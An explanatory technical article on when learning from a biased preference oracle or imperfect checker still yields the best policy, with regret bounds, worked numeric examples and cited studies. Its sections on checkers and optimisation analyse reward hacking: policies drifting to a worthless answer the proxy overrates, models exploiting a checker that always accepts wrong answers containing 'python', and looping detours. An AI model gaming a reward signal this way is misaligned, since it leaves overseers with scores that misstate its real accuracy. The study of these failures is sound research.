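# Learning good policies from a systematically mistaken preference oracle

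## What does it mean to learn the best policy from a mistaken source of feedback?

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from judgements instead of a written objective. A person, another model or a fixed rule picks the better of two options, and the learner adjusts its behaviour to produce the kind of option that gets picked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a language model trained on raw text into an assistant, works like this. The source of the judgements is called a preference oracle, or oracle for short, although it is not guaranteed to be right.

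An oracle can err at random or in a consistent direction, for instance by favouring long answers over short ones. A consistent error recurs each time the learner asks, so more of the same feedback does not average it away. The question is when a learner can still reach the behaviour that is best by its designers' intended objective. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard method tacitly assumes that the behaviour that is best by the score inferred from comparisons is also best by the true score. This assumption can fail when the oracle is biased.

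### Policies, true reward and regret

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, either by naming one action or by giving a probability to each. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. The true reward is the score that expresses the intended objective, and a policy's expected value is its average true reward over the situations that occur and the policy's own random choices. A best (or optimal) policy has the highest expected value. Regret is the shortfall from that maximum, so if the best policy averages 0.8 and the learned one averages 0.4, the regret is 0.4. In online learning, where the learner acts while still learning, regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all rounds.

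Most of the theory uses one of two settings. In a contextual bandit, situations arrive independently and the learner makes a single choice in each. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLHF methods adopt this simplification by treating a whole answer as one action and assuming that one prompt has no effect on the next.

A Markov decision process models a sequence of choices using states, actions, a reward for each step, probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. Suppose one action pays 0.5 immediately and ends the task, while another pays nothing now but leads to a step worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the second action is worth 0.9, so a policy that maximizes only the immediate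 reward has a regret of 0.4. A mistaken judgement can do more harm in a sequence because a wrong early step also changes which states the policy reaches later.

### From comparisons to a proxy reward

Comparing two answers is often much easier for people than writing an ideal one. To turn comparisons into a score, most methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that the oracle prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

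P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

A single prompt might have three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. An unbiased oracle that follows the formula prefers A to B about 60% of the time, B to C equally often, and A to C about 69% of the time. The margin, the difference in true reward between the best answer and the next best, is 0.4.

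The learner sees only the labels, and it uses maximum likelihood to find the scores that make those labels most probable. With two answers, if the oracle picks A in a fraction p of the comparisons, the fitted difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 0.6 gives back roughly 0.4. The fitted scores are a proxy reward, which the learner trains on in place of the true reward. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so 100.8, 100.4 and 100 would fit as well as 0.8, 0.4 and 0. In practice the proxy is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, so labels on some prompts also affect the scores on others.

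The learner then uses the proxy reward to optimise its policy. It could move all its probability to the answer with the highest proxy reward, but RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a coefficient τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(proxy reward / τ). If the reference model gives A, B and C equal chances, the proxy is correct and τ = 0.1, the optimised policy gives A about 98% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.79. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the same formula to train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has no special protection against a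 biased oracle.

A proxy can be accurate on average and still fail at this stage. For Liu, Shi and Sun, the relevant error is the one on the answer that optimisation selects, not the average over the data. If a proxy scores ninety-nine answers correctly and badly overrates the hundredth, its average error looks small, but the optimised policy will give the hundredth answer.

### Noise and bias

The unbiased oracle in the example is wrong about A and B 40% of the time, but this does little harm because its errors are noise and average out. Suppose another oracle adds 0.7 to B's score because B is longer. It then compares 0.8 for A with 1.1 for B, and prefers A with probability σ(−0.3), or about 43%. Because this is below one half, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favour B, the worse option. The table gives the approximate chance that a majority of labels favours A.

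| Labels comparing A with B | Unbiased oracle | Oracle that adds 0.7 to B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 23% |
| 101 | 98% | 7% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | about one in a million |

With few labels, the biased oracle sometimes leads to the right answer by luck. With unlimited labels, the fitted proxy is 0.8 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, up to a constant, so the policy that maximises it gives B, with a regret of 0.4. Better optimisation does not help either. If the policy again starts with equal chances of giving A, B and C, its expected true reward is about 0.48 with a heavy penalty (τ = 1), about 0.42 with a light one (τ = 0.1), and 0.4 with no penalty.

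Noise does increase the amount of data the learner needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser, and the paper's hypothesis is that averaging out the noise takes additional samples. The experiment doesn't test the effect of bias, because the true reward determines the probability of each noisy label.

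*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both kinds of error. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features of an answer. Annotator noise adds a new random number with mean zero to each comparison. The biased teacher instead uses the wrong weights, which are the true weights plus μv, where v is a fixed direction and μ is the strength of the bias. Collecting more comparisons averages out the noise but does not change μv. In the example with A, B and C, v would point towards length.

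Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If the shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they behave like extra noise. If stressful conditions last and push judgements the same way, aggregating the judgements won't remove the shift, even when every rater works alone. Correlation between raters also reduces the number of effectively independent observations. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data yet, but the statistical point holds even if stress doesn't affect raters this way. Raters who share a bias will agree with each other, so checking for agreement won't reveal it.

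Simulated annotators give some idea of how the effects of random and systematic errors differ in practice. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trains a model to predict human ratings from the scores of several judges. The model still explained more than half of the variance in preferences when 30% of the training ratings had random errors of up to 3 points. Consistent shifts of up to 2 points, and especially a compression of the rating scale, did more damage and pushed the figure below 40% when half of the ratings were contaminated. The two figures come from different levels of contamination, so they do not measure the gap between noise and bias, but the difference is in the expected direction.

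The learner can also add to the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly surface features of an answer correlate with human choices and with the choices of trained preference models. Where the correlation is modest in the human labels but strong in the model's choices, the model has probably amplified a slight bias in its data. So the 0.7 in the example need not come from the oracle alone, because a smaller bias in the labels could grow to that size in the proxy.

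### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A learner might aim to recover the true reward, to find the best policy, or only to find a policy whose regret stays below a stated limit. Whether feedback is "good enough" depends on the aim, but discussions of the question often conflate the three.

Recovering the true reward is the most demanding goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that for common kinds of feedback, several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Often this does not matter. By the paper's criterion, feedback suffices for a purpose if every reward function compatible with it gives the same result for that purpose. Suppose an oracle always picks the answer with the higher true reward, and it prefers A to B and B to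 C. These labels fit rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, but also 0.8, 0.79 and 0. No number of such labels can distinguish the two, yet the best policy gives A under both. The best policy can also be learned from a wrong reward. If the biased oracle had added only 0.3 to B, the proxy would have been wrong, but A would still have come first.

Limiting regret can take far fewer labels than finding the best policy. If A is better than B by only 0.01, an unbiased Bradley–Terry oracle prefers A 50.25% of the time. The learner needs about 160,000 labels before that preference is two standard errors from 50%, and choosing A over B gains only 0.01. A learner that tolerates a regret of 0.05 can stop much earlier. But to know that its regret is within the limit, the learner needs the sizes of the differences, and the errorless oracle above reveals only how the options rank. Choosing B gives a regret of 0.4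 under one of the compatible reward functions and 0.01 under the other.

Sizes matter even more when one rule has to serve several prompts. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a trained model as a limited set of strategies that it assigns to queries, not all of which it can distinguish. The following numbers fit the paper's simplest example, in which the model must use one strategy for three queries.

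| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Contrary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The robust strategy is best overall but never wins a query. Standard RLHF behaves here like a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, and selects the bold strategy by 4 points to 3. If each 0.9 were 0.1, every comparison would come out the same, but the bold strategy would be best, by 2 to 0.3. The labels are identical in both cases, so no algorithm that sees only the labels can be right in both, whatever voting rule it uses.

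Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pretrained model in their framework and any training algorithm, there is an objective for which even unlimited, noiseless comparisons lead to a policy worse than the best attainable one. The factor by which it is worse grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar impossibility result and reports that, in a training run with direct preference optimisation, some of 100 validation examples got steadily worse throughout. The training was trading off performance on different prompts with no information about how much each prompt mattered.

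The difficulty disappears if the policy can choose freely for every prompt, because the order of the answers is then enough to find the best policy. An oracle whose noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula above exactly would also help, because the frequency of its errors reveals the size of each difference. This depends on the exact form of the noise, and Zhao and colleagues find that the impossibility remains under a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores.

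### When a best policy exists at all

If there is a true reward and finitely many answers, some answer has the highest score, so a best policy exists. A best policy also exists in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. If there are only preferences and no true reward, a best policy may not exist.

Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so whichever answer a policy gives, most raters would have preferred a particular other one. This is the Condorcet paradox. An answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and here there is none. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the optimal policy as the one that picks the Condorcet winner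 in each situation, and notes that optimality becomes ill-defined where none exists. Individuals can also have circular preferences, as in experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky cited in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023).

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, a reward function can reproduce the majority's ranking of every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty, provided that each rater's ranking is drawn at random from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly favoured. That assumption is more realistic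 for matters of taste than for questions with a checkable answer.

There can still be a best answer when other answers form a cycle. In another of their examples, three answers beat each other in a circle, while a fourth beats each of them, preferred by 53%, 52% and 51% of the raters. Cycles among policies can arise even when the outcomes themselves have a clear order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three policies that draw numbers at random, one from 2, 4 and 9, one from 1, 6 and 8, and one from 3, 5 and 7, where the higher number wins. Each beats the next with probability 5/9, and the last beats the first with the same probability. If these were the only policies available, none would be best by comparison. If a policy that always produces 9 were also available, it would be the best.

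One response to cycles is to aim instead for a von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half the time against any other policy. For X, Y and Z, it gives each answer a third of the time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that such a policy always exists and that it matches the optimal policy when a reward function underlies the preferences. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) adds the practical advantage that copying an option does not affect the von Neumann winner, though it can change the winner under a Borda count. But winning comparisons is a different objective from earning true reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that the mixture reflects the raters' disagreement without resolving it.

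In tasks with a sequence of choices, there may be no optimal policy even when the preferences contain no cycles. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative from every point the task can reach. In their counterexample, the agent chooses "stay" or "jump" at each of two steps, and a fair coin is tossed after each choice. The preferences are strange but complete and free of cycles: more jumps are better if the course of events is certain to begin with a stay followed by heads, and fewer are better in all other cases. At the start, heads is not certain, so the best policy never jumps. After a stay and heads, jumping is better under the same preferences, so no policy is best at both points.

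Consistency rules this out. It requires that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third prospect. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that when preferences can rank any two prospects, contain no cycles and are consistent, a deterministic optimal policy exists. The theorem covers tasks of finite length with finitely many observations and actions. Expressing preferences as a reward function requires two further conditions, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Consistency must hold in a stricter form, and whenever one prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as it. A rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties fails the mixture condition, so no single reward function expresses it, but it still has an optimal policy.

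None of these conditions requires the preferences to be right. The oracle that adds 0.7 for length meets all of them, because a reward function with values 0.8, 1.1 and 0 generates its preferences, and they have exactly one best policy, which is to give answer B.

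## Which systematic mistakes leave the best policy unchanged?

A biased proxy reward leads to the best policy whenever the option with the highest proxy reward also has the highest true reward. This can happen when the errors are small compared with the gap in true reward between the best option and the next best, or when they are large but follow a pattern that preserves the ranking.

### Errors smaller than half the margin

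Suppose the proxy reward of every option lies within e of its true reward. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy, a\* for the best option and â for the option with the highest proxy. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − e ≥ r̂(a\*) − e ≥ r(a\*) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no option has a higher proxy than â. The regret is therefore at most 2e. If the margin exceeds 2e, every option other than a\* has regret above 2e, so â must be a\* and the regret is zero.

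Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so we can add the same constant to every proxy reward before measuring the largest error, e. In the running example, the true rewards are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and an oracle that adds 0.3 to B for its length produces proxy rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0. Without a shift, e is 0.3, so 2e is 0.6, which is more than the margin of 0.4. Subtracting 0.15 from all three proxy rewards lowers e to 0.15, so 2e is 0.3 and the theorem guarantees that A stays first. If the bonus is 0.7 instead, the smallest 2e that any shift can achieve is 0.7. The theorem then bounds the regret at 0.7, and the actual regret is 0.4.

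The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A bonus of 0.7 for C would leave A ahead, 0.8 to 0.7, and a bonus for A would only widen its lead. But if we know only the size of the errors, not their direction, no weaker condition guarantees that the best policy stays the same, because lowering A by e and raising B by e reverses their order once 2e exceeds the margin.

Errors that do not change the order of the scores are harmless to a policy that simply maximises the proxy. With the usual RLHF penalty, the policy also depends on the sizes of the scores, so such errors can change it. With τ = 0.1 and equal starting chances, the bonus of 0.3 lowers the probability of A from 98% to 73%, and the expected true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.69.

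If the aim is to maximise the penalised objective (true reward minus the penalty), the loss from a proxy with errors up to e is at most e²/(2τ). The loss equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned policy from the ideal one, and for small errors this divergence grows with the square of the error. With τ = 1 and the 0.7 bonus, the limit is 0.061 and the actual loss is 0.059. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, use a quadratic inequality for such losses to study learners whose class of reward functions is too simple to contain the true one. They too measure the worst mismatch over all situations and actions. Their main guarantees also require the learner to know the size of the mismatch in advance, which is a demanding requirement when the errors come from an unaudited oracle.

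In a sequence of choices, errors accumulate. If the proxy for each step is within e of the true reward, the value of any policy changes by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ). By the argument above, the regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ). For an error of 0.01 per step, this bound is 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 0.99.

A constant error has no effect on a single choice, but it can change the best policy in a sequence of choices if the agent influences how long the task lasts. In the earlier choice between 0.5 now and 1 at the next step, waiting is better when γ = 0.9. If the proxy deducts 0.5 at every step, taking the 0.5 and ending the task is worth 0, while waiting is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the agent now prefers to stop early.

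### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually know a proxy's average error on some dataset, but the margin theorem requires a bound on the largest error. Whether the average is enough depends on how well the data cover the options. The regret is at most the error on a\* plus the error on â. If the average error is δ and each of these two options appears in the data with probability at least p, the two errors together cannot exceed δ/p. For a fixed set of options and fixed data that cover all of them, a small enough average error therefore guarantees the best policy. For any fixed average error, however, the regret can be large if the data rarely include a\* or â, because an option with a probability of one in a thousand can have an error a thousand times the average.

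Language models have so many possible answers that p is tiny for almost all of them, and optimisation favours the answers that the proxy overrates. Suppose a reference model gives a certain kind of worthless answer once in a thousand attempts. The proxy scores this answer at 1.8 and correctly scores all the others at 0.8, so its average error is only 0.0018. The table shows how often a policy gives the worthless answer, depending on how strongly it optimises the proxy.

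| How the policy uses the proxy | Chance of the worthless answer |
|---|---|
| One sample from the reference model, no optimisation | 0.1% |
| Best of 100 samples | 10% |
| Best of 1,000 samples | 63% |
| Optimised with a heavy penalty (τ = 1) | 0.3% |
| Optimised with a moderate penalty (τ = 0.2) | 13% |
| Optimised with a light penalty (τ = 0.1) | 96% |

The proxy and its average error are the same in every row. A penalty protects the policy only while it outweighs the overrating. The level at which the penalty stops working depends on how rare the answer is and how overrated it is, neither of which can be determined from the average error.

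*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, by Fluri and colleagues, states the general conclusion in its title. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, which sets out the line of research that paper belongs to, warns that the distance between two reward functions can be misleading. They can be arbitrarily close and rank all policies in opposite orders, or arbitrarily far apart and rank them identically. For example, rewards of 0.0008, 0.0004 and 0 are very close to −0.0008, −0.0004 and 0 but give the opposite ranking. The regret is tiny in absolute terms, as the 2e limit requires, but it equals everything there was to gain. Multiplying every reward by a thousand, on the other hand, produces enormous errors without changing the best policy.

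### Distortions that keep the order

Multiplying by a positive number is one of many distortions that preserve the order of the options. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this idea to model human bias in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. Earlier models of ratings added an unknown constant for each option, as the length bonus does, and a large enough constant makes the best option impossible to identify. Ji and colleagues instead assume that the average rating is h(r), where h is strictly increasing. Their example is a severe rater whose scores average r² on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, this turns 0.8, 0.4 and 0 into 0.64, 0.16 and 0, so A remains first.

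Whether people's bias has this form is an empirical question. The paper argues that bias should not prevent people from recognising the best action on average, an assumption that excludes the length bias.

A distortion that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow learning. If two answers have true rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, squaring the rewards shrinks the difference from 0.1 to 0.03. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the learner needs about eleven times as many. For ratings, Ji and colleagues prove that with squared scores the regret can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4) in the number of samples n, even if the data cover every option equally. The usual rate without distortion is n^(−1/2). At the slower rate, halving the regret takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much.

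Poor coverage can prevent a method from learning the best policy, not just slow it down. A standard cautious method scores each option at the low end of its plausible range, which makes rarely seen options less attractive. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which the ratings order the options correctly on average and the data cover the best option, but this method's expected regret never falls to zero. The noise in the ratings has heavier tails than the method allows for, so a bad option with only a few ratings can look excellent by chance.

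These results seem to favour comparisons, since learning from an unbiased Bradley–Terry oracle achieves the faster n^(−1/2) rate. But that sets biased ratings against unbiased comparisons. To make the contest fair, Ji and colleagues define a biased Bradley–Terry model, in which the oracle compares h(r) instead of r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(h(r(A)) − h(r(B))).

They then consider one situation with two options, average ratings between 0 and 1, and equal numbers of ratings for each option. Finding the better option with a given confidence takes fewer than s²/4 times as many ratings as comparisons, where s² measures the variance of the noise in the ratings. If s is 0.5, it takes less than a sixteenth as many. Comparisons could only require fewer samples if s exceeded 2, which is twice the width of the rating scale. A rating contains more information than a choice between two options, so comparisons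 have no advantage when both have the same bias.

Because comparisons work well in practice, Ji and colleagues infer that people are probably less biased when they compare than when they rate. They do not measure the bias of either kind of feedback.

### Uncertain outcomes

An oracle that always ranks outcomes correctly can still lead a learner to the policy with the lower average when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose policy X yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, while policy Y always yields 1. X averages 4 and Y averages 1. An oracle that sees one outcome from each policy and always picks the higher one will pick Y 60% of the time. A learner that follows the majority of these judgements therefore chooses Y, even though each judgement is correct.

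Fitting scores to the outcomes does not solve the problem, because the oracle's choices of 10 over 1 and 1 over 0 fit scores of 10, 1 and 0 but also scores of 2, 1 and 0. X is worth 4 under the first set and 0.8 under the second, while Y is worth 1 under both, so the two sets rank X and Y differently. A distortion preserves the order of averages for all probabilities only if it has the form a·r + b with a > 0. Any other increasing function reverses some pair of gambles.

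A less accurate oracle can do better here because its noise makes a win by 10 count for more than a win by 1. If the oracle follows the Bradley–Terry formula, it prefers an outcome of 1 to an outcome of 0 about 73% of the time and almost always prefers 10 to 1. It then favours Y in only 44% of the comparisons, so the majority is right. The majority favours Y once the oracle picks 1 over 0 more than five times in six.

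Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, study how far a learner can get without knowing how the oracle turns differences in reward into probabilities. The function that does this is the link function, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is σ. Zhang and Ying assume only that the link function is strictly increasing and smooth, has a positive slope at zero, gives 50% for equal rewards and treats the two options symmetrically. To deal with uncertain outcomes, they let the oracle compare whole batches, and the probability of its choice depends on the difference between the batches' average returns. (A return is the total reward of one complete run.)

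The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. It runs the old and the new policy to produce N pairs of batches, with D runs in each batch.
3. It asks the oracle which batch in each pair is better and takes a majority vote.
4. It moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new policy wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

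Only the sign of the difference in value matters for the update, so the algorithm never has to convert a frequency into a reward. On average, the steps point uphill. With suitable settings, the slope of the true value at the learned policy is at most of the order of

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√k · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of updates and k the slope of the link function at zero. ε_D is the difference in value below which the oracle may fail to favour the better policy when it compares batches of size D. The theorem also requires the true value to vary smoothly with the parameters.

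More updates shrink the first term and more comparisons shrink the second, but neither affects the third. The third term depends on the batch size D through ε_D, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/√D. Policies X and Y show why larger batches help. An errorless oracle that compares average returns favours Y 60% of the time with single runs, 36% with batches of two and about 8% with batches of five. In practice the gain is limited because, as Zhang and Ying acknowledge, a person cannot reliably average the quality of many runs.

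The result covers a wide range of oracles, but each must give the option with the better average return the better chance of winning. The oracle that adds 0.7 for length does not, so a majority vote would lead the algorithm towards B. The theorem also guarantees only a stationary policy, where the slope of the true value is close to zero, and such a policy may not be the best.

### Checkers that pass or fail an answer

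For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the preference oracle with a checker that scores an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). If the error rates are uniform, their effect on the best policy is easy to derive.

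Let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, and suppose that nothing else about an answer affects these chances. A policy that is right with probability q then has an expected proxy reward of

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f = f + Jq, where J = 1 − m − f.

J, also known as Youden's index, is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. If J is positive, the proxy rises with accuracy, so the policy with the highest proxy is also the most accurate. A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3 and still ranks every pair of policies correctly. The distortion has the form a·r + b, so the ranking also stays correct when outcomes are uncertain.

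Error rates can differ between prompts without changing the best policy, as long as J is positive on every prompt and the policy can choose freely for each one. If the policy must use one strategy for several prompts, unequal error rates can make a worse strategy score higher. Suppose J is 0.9 on one prompt and 0.2 on another. One strategy solves them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the other with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8. The second strategy solves more prompts on average (1.2 against 0.9), but the first scores higher when the probabilities are weighted by J (0.60 against 0.52).

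Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, add a theory of how training proceeds under uniform errors. They analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average and weakens the rest. In the simplest version, the share p of wrong answers changes over time as

dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. At J = 0 there is no systematic change. Noise with a positive J therefore affects the rate of learning and not its "fate", and Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps.

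That estimate is optimistic late in training. By the paper's own formulas, the error remaining after training time t is proportional to 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only to 1/t if it sometimes does. With such rejections, cutting the error to a hundredth takes a hundred times as long, instead of ten times. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes finds a correct answer, since training can't reinforce answers the model never produces.

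El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that training with uniform errors and a positive J ends at a strictly lower accuracy than training with a perfect checker, however long it runs, though still above the reference model. Their conclusion appears to be the opposite because they use a fixed penalty for moving away from the reference model. Errors shrink the differences in reward by the factor J but leave the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as making the penalty heavier.

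A simplified calculation, without GRPO's division by s, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and τ is 0.25. The penalised optimum is right 93% of the time with a perfect checker and 45% of the time with J = 0.3. Multiplying τ by J, which reduces it to 0.075, would restore the 93%. The best policy is the same in both papers, but a fixed penalty keeps the learner further from it.

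Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, reports further details of this experiment. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. So the kind of error mattered somewhat even at equal J, at least within a fixed amount of training.

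Another experiment in the survey reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. So a positive J preserves the best policy in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn it.

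### One favoured type of wrong answer

The result depends mainly on the assumption that errors are uniform. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, except that it always accepts wrong answers containing a certain phrase. If these make up 1% of the wrong answers at the start, the overall false positive rate is 10.9%, and J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.79, well above zero. But a policy that always gives wrong answers containing the phrase gets an average reward of 1, while a policy that is always right gets 0.9, so the policy the checker rewards most has an accuracy of zero.

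Whether the best policy changes depends on the acceptance rate of each answer, not the average over groups of answers. For a policy that can choose freely on every prompt, the proxy-best answer is correct if some correct answer has a higher chance of acceptance than every wrong one. False rejections therefore matter much less than false acceptances. A checker may reject most correct answers for their format without changing which answers are best, as long as one correct format is accepted. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English. But a single type of wrong answer that is always accepted can be enough to change the optimum.

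*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests such errors in controlled arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the condition above, because a correct answer was then more likely to be accepted. The study concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the course of training well, because both average over the pattern of the errors.

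On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Both have a positive J, about 0.90 and 0.50, so uniform errors at these rates would leave the best policy unchanged. For the language model, it matters more whether some kind of wrong answer passes almost every time. The rule-based checker showed no sign of this, though a sample without false positives can't rule out rare ones.

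### Judging by regret instead of reward

In a task with several steps, a proxy can be wrong about almost every reward and still have the same best policies. An important example is a mistake about what people's preferences mean. Learners usually assume that an oracle comparing two short segments of behaviour prefers the one with more total reward. People may instead prefer the segment with better decisions. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the steps towards it.

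Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens if the oracle judges decisions in this way and the learner takes the judgements to be about reward. They describe the quality of a decision by the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

V\*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of first taking action a and then acting optimally. The advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so it is the negative of the regret from a single decision. If the oracle follows the Bradley–Terry formula with sums of advantages instead of sums of rewards, the "reward" that the learner fits is A\*, up to a constant.

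Knox and colleagues prove that maximising A\* as if it were the reward gives the same optimal policies as maximising the true reward. No action earns more than zero, and every state has an action that earns zero, so the best possible total is zero. A policy achieves this total only by always choosing actions with zero advantage, which are the optimal actions under the true reward. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the best possible future total is zero however it is weighted.

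In the two-step task above, taking the immediate payment of 0.5 has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Waiting has an advantage of 0, and so does collecting the 1 at the next step. The mistaken proxy is wrong by 0.9 on the immediate payment and by 1 on the later one. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case bound allows a regret of up to 20, but the agent still waits and its regret is zero. The errors cancel out over a whole trajectory because A\* equals the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, which adds a bonus for progress and subtracts the same amount when progress is lost.

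The exact result assumes that the best action in each state has a fitted value of exactly zero. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine a constant added to every value, and limited data add other errors. Suppose all the fitted values are too high by 0.1 in an undiscounted task. Finishing the task has a true advantage of 0, so it earns 0.1 once. A detour that leads back to the same state has a true advantage of −0.05, so it earns 0.05 each time, and an agent that maximises the total repeats it forever. If all the values are instead too low by 0.1, every further step lowers the total, and the agent ends the task as soon as it can, even where it ought to continue.

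Both failures disappear if the learner takes the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, without adding up future values. In the first case, it compares 0.1 with 0.05 and finishes the task. An error can then change the policy only if it reverses the order of actions within a state, so the margin condition for single choices applies again.

Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the fitted values in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with artificial preferences based on regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better method from the sign of the highest total the agent could earn by going round a loop. Shifting the values so that the maximum in every state was zero removed the differences. A less intrusive remedy is to include comparisons that contain steps after the end of the task, where nothing more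 happens and the reward is zero. This moved the maxima closer to zero, but not all the way.

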